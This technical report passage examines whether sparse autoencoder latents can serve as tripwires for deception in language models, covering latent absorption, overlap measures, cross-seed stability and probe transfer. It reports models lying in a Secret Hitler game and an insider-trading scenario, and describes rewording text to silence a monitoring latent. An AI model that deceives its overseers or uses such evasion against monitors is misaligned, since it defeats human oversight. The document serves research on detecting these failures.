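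### The rare latents a tripwire needs

A tripwire will probably need latents that fire much less often than those in either study. The latents that Huang and colleagues call "rare" fire on at least one activation in 200, whereas the average latent in the 65,000-latent SAE described earlier fires on about one token in 800. In Huang and colleagues' widest SAE at *k* = 128, about 8,760 of the 11,892 live latents (74%) fired too seldom to count even as "rare", so the averages exclude them.

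Tian and colleagues included much rarer latents, down to about one firing per 133,000 tokens. That is still frequent for an alarm limited to about one false trigger per million tokens, as in the earlier example of 1,000-token replies. A latent that fired about once per million tokens would yield about two passages in 2 million tokens, so the filter would exclude it. Collecting 15 passages would take about 15 million tokens.

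An operator could instead use a latent that fires more often and set a high threshold for the alarm. The test would then have to count how often the latent crosses that threshold on reworded text, since weaker firing wouldn't set off the alarm.

It isn't clear that very rare latents are less sensitive. Huang and colleagues found much lower sensitivity in their rare group than among latents active on at least half of activations, which scored above 0.95. But Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.06 between sensitivity and frequency among the latents that passed their filters. An operator therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the specific latents used in the alarm rather than rely on the dictionary's average.

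### Translation and deliberate rewording

Latents can fail on translations more often than on paraphrases in the same language. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The test covered latents in SAEs for Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. At layer 53, these latents failed to fire on 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of the Serbian sentences in the Latin alphabet and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. Switching alphabets changes only the letters, so the extra misses in Cyrillic can't come from a difference in meaning.

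Requiring the latents to fire in both English and Russian excluded those that fire only in English, so a typical latent might do worse. But Karne read only the last token of each sentence, and a latent that didn't fire there may have fired earlier. In a manual check of 60 misses, only 58% of the sentences also contained the labelled concept. In the rest, the label probably misdescribed what made the latent fire.

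Deliberately searching for wording that silences a latent can lower its activation far more than random rewording. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that fired more on written reasoning than on ordinary text. They excluded those that a few inserted words could trigger and tested 248 of the rest. For each latent, Gemini 3 Pro tried to rewrite the reasoning passages that activated it most strongly, keeping their meaning but pushing the activation below 5% of its maximum. It also wrote text that contained no reasoning but might trigger the latent.

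None of the 248 latents passed. The search ran for up to ten rounds per latent and kept the failures it found, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording would stop a latent from activating. It shows what someone trying to evade a tripwire might achieve if they could see the latent's activations and keep rewriting.

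## Measuring overlap between latents and across training runs

When a latent does not fire on some cases of a concept, a different latent often does, so an operator needs to know which latents in a dictionary are related and how. Overlap measures quantify how closely two latents are related by comparing their directions or the tokens on which they fire. These measures need no labelled examples, which makes them attractive for a concept such as deception, but two measures can give opposite results for the same pair. They can also compare dictionaries trained separately on one model, to check whether a latent is specific to a single training run.

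### Comparing directions and firing

The cheapest measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, which requires only the SAE's weights:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

Leask and colleagues checked decoder cosine similarity against activation similarity for latents from two GPT-2 SAEs. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the two measures agreed closely, with an R² of 0.87.

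Low cosines are harder to interpret, because even among thousands of random directions, the best match will have a cosine noticeably above zero. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore reports every similarity score next to the score for random dictionaries. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.08. The "short" latent's cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S is only slightly higher, so a search by direction could easily miss it.

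Co-firing measures count tokens instead. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of tokens on which both latents fire, $n_{10}$ the number on which only latent *i* fires, and $n_{01}$ the number on which only latent *j* fires. The Jaccard index is the share of tokens with both latents active among those with at least one active:

$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}$$

Conditional firing is the probability that one latent fires given that the other does:

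$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}}$$

It has a different value in each direction, so unlike the Jaccard index, it can show that all of one latent's cases lie inside another's. If latent *j* fires only where latent *i* does, but *i* fires 100 times as often, their Jaccard index is 0.01, which looks like almost no overlap.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether latents that fire together also point in similar directions. They grouped the 16,000 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B by co-firing and again by decoder direction, and the two groupings agreed far more than expected by chance. Of five co-firing measures, the phi coefficient (the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables) gave the best agreement. But the groups were as broad as "code and mathematics", so we can infer little from the result about any particular pair of latents.

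Their way of counting would also hide absorption. Two latents counted as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A parent latent that doesn't fire on "short" will usually fire on another S word nearby, so it would still appear to overlap with the latent that absorbs it. To detect absorption, an operator has to count firings on the same token.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two possible causes of co-firing, which apply even on single tokens. The latents may jointly represent one concept, or they may represent separate concepts that tend to appear together in text. The paper adds that latents that fire on nearly every input will co-fire with all other latents.

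### What absorption does to each measure

The two-latent model in Chanin and colleagues' proof can be used to calculate how absorption affects each measure. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the weights in that proof, not results from the paper. The parent feature occurs with the child on 5% of tokens ($p_{11} = 0.05$) and without it on 20% ($p_{10} = 0.20$), and the child never occurs alone.

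The parent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_1$ and the child's is $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$, so their cosine is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

This rises from 0 without absorption to 0.71 with full absorption. As long as δ is below 1, the parent latent still fires on all its cases, so the Jaccard index is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2. At full absorption the two latents never fire together, so the index drops to 0.

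| δ | Decoder cosine | Jaccard | Parent fires, given that child fires | Correlation of activations | Parent's activation on child's cases | Parent's recall at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.40 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.26 | 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 100% | −0.06 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0% | −0.11 | 0 | 80% |

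The Jaccard index gives no early warning of absorption, because it changes only when absorption is complete and the parent latent no longer activates on 20% of its cases. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 misses those cases much earlier. At δ = 0.6, the parent latent activates at only 0.4 on them, while the Jaccard index is still 0.2.

An operator can partly fix this by counting a latent as firing only when it passes the alarm's threshold. The Jaccard index would then be 0 at δ = 0.6. But an index of 0 is hard to notice, because almost every pair of latents in a large dictionary has an index close to 0. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 800 would have an index of about 0.0006.

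The correlation of activations is more informative, because it falls steadily as the decoder cosine rises. Between Leask and colleagues' two SAEs, latents with similar directions also had similar activations. Two latents in the same SAE that share a direction but rarely or only weakly fire together are therefore worth examining more closely.

In this model, the cosine between the encoder rows is $-\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, the negative of the decoder cosine, because the parent latent has learned to switch off when the child appears. An operator could therefore also search the weights for pairs with a positive decoder cosine and a negative encoder cosine. This is only a prediction from a toy model, and pairs related in other ways might show the same pattern.

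A cosine of 0.71 is also not a dependable sign of full absorption, because it applies only when the two features are equally strong. If the child feature is *s* times as strong as the parent, a latent that fully absorbs the parent has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ with the parent. At *s* = 8 that is 0.12, the value for "short". If the child were more than about 2.3 times as strong, the cosine would fall below 0.4, the lower of the two thresholds that Leask and colleagues used to decide whether latents were related. Specific concepts that the model represents strongly can therefore absorb a general one without looking similar to it.

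### Telling four relations apart

Two latents may be duplicates, halves of a split, a parent and its absorber, or detectors of distinct concepts that occur together. An operator should treat these cases differently. A duplicate adds nothing to an alarm, the other half of a split or an absorber catches cases the alarm would otherwise miss, and a latent for a distinct concept mostly adds false alarms.

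The table below, also original to this report, lists what the definitions and the toy model predict for each relation. Nobody has tested the full set of predictions on a real dictionary.

| Relation | Decoder cosine | Jaccard, same token | Conditional firing | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 100% both ways | Two very similar concepts |
| Halves of a split | Moderate to high | Near 0 | Near 0% both ways | Full absorption |
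| Parent and partial absorber | Low to moderate | The child's share of the parent's cases | Near 100% from child to parent, lower in reverse | A general and a specific concept without absorption |
| Parent and full absorber | Low to moderate | 0 | 0% both ways | A split, or unrelated latents if the cosine is low |
| Distinct but correlated concepts | Usually near 0 | Depends on how often they coincide | Can be high either way | Partial absorption with a low cosine |

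Only duplicates have a fairly recognisable pattern, and even that pattern is not conclusive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranged the latents of SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINO, into family trees. About 1,700 latents for CLIP and 700 for DINO had a Jaccard index above 0.5 with their closest sibling. The paper calls these latents potentially redundant because its measures could not separate very similar latents from true duplicates.

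Splits and full absorption look alike because absorption is, in effect, an uneven split, in which one latent covers most of the concept and another covers a small part. A probe trained on labelled cases can help distinguish them. In the toy model at full absorption, the general concept's direction has a cosine of 1 with the parent latent and 0.71 with the child. If two latents had divided the concept evenly, both would have about the same cosine with that direction. For an alarm, the remedy in both cases is to read both latents and measure the false positive rate again.

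Confusing correlation with absorption does more harm. A latent for talk of money might fire on many deceptive messages, because scams are often about money. Adding it to a deception alarm would raise recall on a test set full of scams, but the alarm would also flag ordinary invoices. The overlap measures can help shortlist latents to examine, but deciding which ones belong in the alarm requires labelled cases, including harmless ones that resemble the target.

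Decoder similarity also doesn't identify latents with low sensitivity, as Tian and colleagues found.

### Matching latents from different training runs

An SAE's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn the same latents, this is some evidence that the latents reflect the model. The latents will be in a different order in each SAE, so a researcher has to match them before comparing them.

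The simplest method takes each latent's closest counterpart in the other dictionary, but several latents can then share one counterpart. One-to-one matching forbids this. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, score two dictionaries of *m* latents by

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\left|\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j)\right|$$

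Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$ are decoder directions from the two SAEs, and *M* ranges over all ways of pairing every latent in one with a different latent in the other. The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. Because of the absolute value, two latents with opposite directions count as a perfect match, although an alarm that uses one could not use the other instead.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) apply a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They compute one matching from the decoder directions and another from the encoder rows. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. In TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared between two seeds. In SAEs with about 32,000 latents for the small model Pythia 160M,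 42% were shared.

As Paulo and Belrose trained more SAEs, the share of latents found in only one of them fell slowly. When they compared nine of the Pythia SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The fraction of shared latents fell when they made the SAEs wider or raised *k*, and rose when they trained them longer.

These figures are much worse than the 6% of unmatched latents that Leask and colleagues found. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier result came from smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, and they too found more agreement in SAEs of that type. They also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs (the published Gemma SAEs used in many of the studies above) started from the same seed. Agreement among those SAEs may therefore be higher than it would be among SAEs trained from different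 seeds.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that good design choices make high consistency achievable. They report a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, but this is an average cosine similarity, not the share of latents that have a match. If 60% of latents had matches at 0.98 and the other 40% at 0.53, the average would be 0.80 even though 40% failed the 0.7 rule.

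Agreement between training runs can also be low when SAEs recover the true features but have too many latents. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, SAEs with 160 latents had to recover 80 known features. They scored 0.95 for matching the true features but only 0.77 for matching one another, because several latents could represent the same feature and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60, respectively.

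The reported number therefore depends heavily on the choice of rule. For each comparison, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of latents with a best cosine above 0.7, and the share that also pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test. Comparing the results with random dictionaries is also useful, because *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that when computing power was limited, reconstruction could look fully trained while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of chance.

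The cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary. It comes from Leask and colleagues' stitching experiments on GPT-2, and later studies adopted it to decide whether two latents are the same. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.7, projecting one onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length.

### Stable latents and unstable ones

An average over the whole dictionary doesn't show whether a particular latent will reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, and took one as the anchor. A latent's reappearance probability is the share of the other *N* = 95 SAEs that contain a close match:

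$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average latent reappeared in about three quarters of runs.

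To find out which latents mattered more, they zeroed random samples of stable and unstable latents, including four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected the reconstruction or the model's next-word predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Stable latents therefore carry most of the signal that the SAE captures.

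Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Typical examples were word fragments such as "wr" at the start of a word. Descriptions of stable latents were more often about phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related words.

A control experiment suggests that stability across training runs is a useful check on labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic labelling still gave some latents high scores, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. A latent with a convincing label may therefore not reflect a concept the model has learned if it does not reappear in other runs.

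The share of unstable latents varied with the type of SAE. At a similar number of active latents, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. JumpReLU SAEs were in between, with 3% unstable latents and 88% of the variance explained. Longer training reduced the unstable share in the main TopK setting, but not below about 8%.

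Testing for stability in this way means training many SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single SAE. For TopK SAEs on a small Pythia model, six simple statistics predicted latent stability with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was a latent's average decoder cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated latents to be the most stable.

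Having many close neighbours is therefore not a reason for an operator to discard a latent, although each neighbour needs checking as a possible split or absorber. The method considers only latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about once in 13,000, which limits its use for tripwires. A predictor fitted on the Pythia model also ranked GPT-2's latents worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics for GPT-2.

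### A tripwire tied to one latent

An operator who retrains an SAE can't assume that the tripwire's latent will still exist. At the rate Paulo and Belrose found for Llama, a randomly chosen latent would have a 70% chance of having no counterpart under their rule. The rare latents that tripwires need may be even less likely to have one. In the Pythia SAEs, the latents that fired least often tended to have no counterpart in any other run, though some that fired frequently had none either.

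An unstable latent can still be a good detector. Paulo and Belrose describe one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its firing with 87% accuracy, although its cosine similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10. An operator who kept the same SAE could use such a latent as an alarm, but would have less reason than with a stable latent to believe that the model itself treats the concept as a unit.

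The finding that stable latents carry most of the signal is also weaker evidence about tripwires than it seems, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured effects on reconstruction and next-word prediction averaged over ordinary text. A latent for an event that occurs once in a million tokens would hardly affect either average, even if it detected the event perfectly.

Stability across runs doesn't guarantee recall either. Suppose that, in the absorption model, one run has no absorption and another has full absorption. The parent latent has the same decoder direction in both runs, but its encoder rows have a cosine of 0.71. The child latent has the same encoder row in both, but its decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71. Both latents count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's test, even though the parent detects all its cases in the run without absorption and 80% in the run with it.

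Comparing when matched latents fire is a better test than comparing their weights, but it can also be falsely reassuring. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of stable latents and those of their best matches. In the example above, the correlation between the two parent latents would be 0.87, despite the missing fifth of cases. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that two latents represent the same thing, but one may still miss cases that an alarm needs to catch.

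The tokens where matched latents disagree may be more useful than the overall score. In the example, every token where only one parent latent fires is an absorbed case, so an operator could find the gap without labels. In real SAEs, many disagreements would be noise or false alarms, and someone would have to read them. The method also misses any case that both runs have absorbed. Such overlap is quite possible because the training objective rewards absorption regardless of the seed.

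Choosing SAEs for their stability could make absorption worse. All three studies that varied *k* in TopK SAEs found more agreement between runs at lower *k*. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, 64% of latents were stable at *k* = 64 but only 3% at *k* = 256, partly because most latents never fired at *k* = 256. But lowering *k* makes SAEs sparser, and sparser SAEs tend to absorb more. Paulo and Belrose use these opposite trends to argue that absorption is not the main reason why runs with different seeds learn different latents.

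### Whether a subspace is a better unit

If individual latents don't reappear, the space they cover might. A subspace is the set of all directions that a group of vectors can form in combination, such as the plane through two arrows. For two subspaces with *r* dimensions each, let the columns of *U* and *V* be perpendicular directions of length one that span them. Their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\|U^{\top}V\|_F^2$$

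where the double bars mean adding up the squares of all the entries. The result is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are completely perpendicular. With *r* = 1 it is just the squared cosine. Two random subspaces in *n* dimensions score about *r*/*n*, so larger subspaces overlap more by chance.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this measure to single concepts in a model that predicts protein structures. For each concept, it takes up to eight latents whose firing correlates with that of a chosen latent and compares the subspace they span with the corresponding subspace from another seed. The model's activations have 384 dimensions, so the chance level for eight latents is about 2%.

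Subspaces have an advantage in the absorption model because the parent and child latents' decoder directions span the same plane for every value of δ. A run with no absorption and a run with full absorption therefore have a subspace overlap of exactly 1, and the plane still contains the information that the parent latent misses.

Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. Individual unstable latents seldom reappeared across runs, but the subspace spanned by one run's unstable latents also captured those of other runs well. They suggest that each run learns different directions within a shared subspace. They tested the idea on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly in every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. They don't claim that every unstable latent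 in a real model arises this way.

Lim and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation does not extend to stable latents. If stable latents were also arbitrary directions in a shared region, a latent's second-best match in another run should fire on many of the same tokens as the latent. The median correlation with the second-best match was 0.03 or less, compared with 0.90 for the best match. Stable latents therefore seem to be distinct units, and an operator gains little by replacing one with a subspace.

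The subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues measured for unstable latents are far too large to serve as an alarm. Their effective size is roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and they cover every kind of unstable latent at once. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so an alarm that measured activity there would respond to almost any text. An alarm for deception would need a small subspace for deception alone, and these results don't show that one exists or that it would reappear in another training run.

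Even a small subspace needs a rule for reading it. In the absorption model, if the child could occur without the parent, an alarm based on total strength in the plane would confuse the two, because each alone would have a strength of 1. Reading the activation along $\mathbf{f}_1$ would solve this, since it gives 1 whenever the parent is present and 0 when the child is alone, at any level of absorption. But finding that direction in a real model requires labelled cases, and the result is a linear probe confined to the subspace.

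The subspace spanned by a group of latents is more useful for maintaining an alarm than for triggering it. After retraining an SAE, an operator can look for new latents whose directions lie largely inside the old group's subspace, including combinations that one-to-one matching would miss. The operator then has to test those candidates on the labelled cases and set the threshold again, because two groups can span the same subspace and still fire on different tokens.

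## Applying the tests to deception and harmful intent

The tests for splitting and absorption worked on first letters because anyone can see whether a word starts with S, but nobody can tell just by looking at a model's answer whether the model meant to mislead. Without a trustworthy list of deceptive and honest cases, an operator can't calculate a deception latent's recall. If the latent stays at zero on an answer that looks deceptive, it may have missed a lie, or there may have been no lie to detect.

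### The missing answer key

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Labelling a case as strategic requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues describe three ways to get this wrong.

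Behaviour that looks like a strategy to deceive can be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. One check is to vary what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines to go out, and keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

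Role-play can look like lying. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility, and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would score the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was writing fiction. When they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

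A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. By contrast, Gemini dropped its MASK characters almost every time they told it to stop role-playing. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a deception latent should not activate.

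Research on human lies has a similar weakness. The meta-analysis *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) estimates that labels nobody can verify may inflate a detector's reported accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

### What researchers use instead

The simplest substitute is an instructed lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to be honest or dishonest and then had them judge factual statements as true or false. This produces thousands of clearly labeled cases. However, the instruction is part of the prompt, so a latent that responds to the word "dishonest" could perfectly separate the honest cases from the dishonest ones without detecting any lie.

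Games give the model a reason to lie, because it wins by concealing a secret role, but it is still playing a part that the prompt assigned. Scenarios with a hidden motive are closer to the deception that worries developers. In a widely used one, a model acting as a stock trader can trade on an inside tip and then has to explain the trade to its manager. Even then, the model may treat the scenario as fiction.

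Hollinsworth and colleagues first establish what the model believes by asking a multiple-choice question in a neutral setting, and keep the question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten. They then add a hint that favours a different answer, and count a switch as deceptive. They run each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get both honest and deceptive answers to the same question, which left 197 to 601 questions per model. Because both answers follow the same prompt, its wording can't be used to tell them apart. However, the hint may have changed the model's belief, in which case the switch would not be deceptive.

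Written reasoning can settle some cases, because a written plan to deceive shows that the model's behavior should be labeled deceptive. But labels taken from written reasoning mark deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it out. Smith and colleagues point out that a test built on these labels can't show whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception that the model puts into words.

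### Silent latents in a game of hidden roles

The most direct test of deception latents is in *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the party game Secret Hitler. Each model is given a prepared transcript of five rounds and the role of Fascist Leader. In the sixth round, other players demand to know the model's party. A rule forbids lying, but nobody enforces it. All 38 models lied at least once, although some were tested only a few times.

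DeLeeuw and colleagues then searched a Gemma SAE of about 16,000 latents for labels such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the latents they found stayed at zero in most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only latent 5665, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The same four also did not activate on selected examples of the stock trader lying to its manager.

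DeLeeuw and colleagues report no firing rates, so readers can't calculate recall from the study. They also leave further control conditions to future work. The lack of an honest-player control matters most for the secrecy latent, because the game's rules are full of hidden roles and secret loyalties. The latent might fire just as strongly for an honest player reading the same rules.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also adjusted more than 100 latents in an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, mostly ones with labels related to deception. Turning these down did not stop the model from lying about its team, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Turning down three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but left the text barely coherent. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", and the researchers accept that this rules out conclusions about spontaneous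 deception.

### Why a failed label isn't missing information

A latent labelled "deception" may represent deception as a subject, as in novels about betrayal or reports about fraud, and have little to do with the model's own lies. In that case, if it doesn't activate when the model lies, this shows only that somebody chose the wrong latent. Researchers can look for better latents by ignoring the labels and comparing how latents activate on lies and on honest answers.

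DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this with 149 prompts about insider trading. Taken together, the latents separated replies in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But the latents that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". They compared trading with refusing to trade, so the result is weak evidence about lying.

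Long and colleagues offer better evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked latents by how much their average activation changed between honest and dishonest instructions. One latent at layer 16 was active almost only under honest instructions, and one at layer 32 was active almost only under dishonest ones. The sets of latents active under honest and neutral instructions overlapped by more than 80%, so the dishonest instruction caused most of the change. However, these latents may represent the instruction to lie, which the prompt states outright, rather than the lying itself.

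The layer 16 latent also shows why a tripwire set to trigger above a threshold would miss a lie whose only sign is a drop in an honesty latent's activation. Triggering on low activation instead wouldn't help much, because such a latent may also be at zero on ordinary text that asserts nothing.

### Many directions, and probes that don't transfer

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked how many separate directions carry information about deception. Six models, from the Qwen 2.5 family and DeepSeek versions trained for reasoning, wrote persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. The test was whether a probe could distinguish the two kinds of argument using the activation on the last token. It did no better than chance in the early layers. Accuracy peaked about two thirds of the way through the model, at around 80% in the ordinary 7B and 14B models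 and 90% in DeepSeek 7B, then fell slightly.

They then deleted the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. These counts are per model; only the probe accuracies are broken down by layer.

A hundred usable directions could come from fewer than a hundred deception features. A probe trained on limited data only approximates a feature's direction, so deleting the probe's direction leaves part of the feature behind. Suppose each new probe has a cosine of 0.5 with what remains of a single feature. Each round then leaves $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or 87%, of the feature's length, and nearly half the original length is left after five rounds. Wrong arguments may also differ from right ones in vocabulary or confidence, which would add more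 usable directions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that one decoder direction will contain the whole signal.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared raw activations with SAE latents. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Gemma 2 27B. The SAE had about 131,000 latents. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns come from probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie.

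| Kind of lie | Raw | SAE | Raw, same kind | SAE, same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity when told to | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The results in the SAE columns are close to those in the raw columns, so the SAE neither lost much of the signal nor isolated it. Results differ much more by whether the probe was trained on the kind of lie being tested. That comparison is not quite even, because the probes trained on the same kind of lie used activations recorded after a follow-up question that asked whether the last answer was deceptive.

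A score below 0.5 means that the probe generally rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. On Mistral Small, at two thirds of the model's depth, the ordinary probe scored 0.13 for denials of hazardous knowledge, while the same-kind probe scored 0.95. An operator who lowered the ordinary probe's threshold would flag mostly honest answers before catching most of the lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to plain fabrications, though they also attribute the result to differences between their artificial training data and the test prompts.

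Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also found that a probe's performance depends on the kind of lie, in this case in Gemma 2 9B. Their standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets. The best single alternative raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each test set raised it to 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results. On one MASK test set, a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the standard probe. Probes trained on part of a test set and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

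### Five explanations for a silent deception latent

When a deception latent stays at zero during an obvious lie, it may be mislabeled, the concept of deception may be split across several latents, or a more specific latent may have absorbed this kind of lie. The concept may also be missing from the dictionary, or the model may not represent it.

Most of these explanations predict a different result from one calculation, which extends the projection measure for absorption. Take a lie and a matched honest answer, and a linear probe that detects the difference, with direction $\mathbf{p}$. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, the change in the probe's score between the two answers is exactly

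$$\Delta(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \Delta f_i\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{p}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{e}$$

Each term in the sum is one latent's share of the change, and the last term is the share outside the dictionary.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | One other latent supplies most of the change on nearly all lies, while the labelled latent fires on text about deception |
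| Split | Different latents supply it for different kinds of lie, and recall rises as a k-sparse probe gains latents |
| Absorption | The labelled latent supplies it for most lies, and one specific latent supplies it where the labelled latent is silent |
| Missing from the dictionary | The last term supplies most of it, and a probe on the rebuilt activations fails |
| No such representation | No probe detects the lies, or each probe works only on the kind of lie it was trained on |

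A large share is not enough to establish absorption, because a latent for a related topic can also have one. As a further check, the operator can zero the suspected absorber, which should make the model less likely to lie, or at least change how it answers a question about its own honesty. The operator also needs examples of lies on which the labelled latent fires. If it never fires on a lie, there is no general deception latent whose role a more specific one could have taken over.

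A missing representation is the hardest explanation to confirm, since a failed probe may have read the wrong layer or token. A model can also deceive without having a deception feature. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Its search may find each of these moves separately, without any part of the program representing "discovered attack". They expect simple, trained kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms too.

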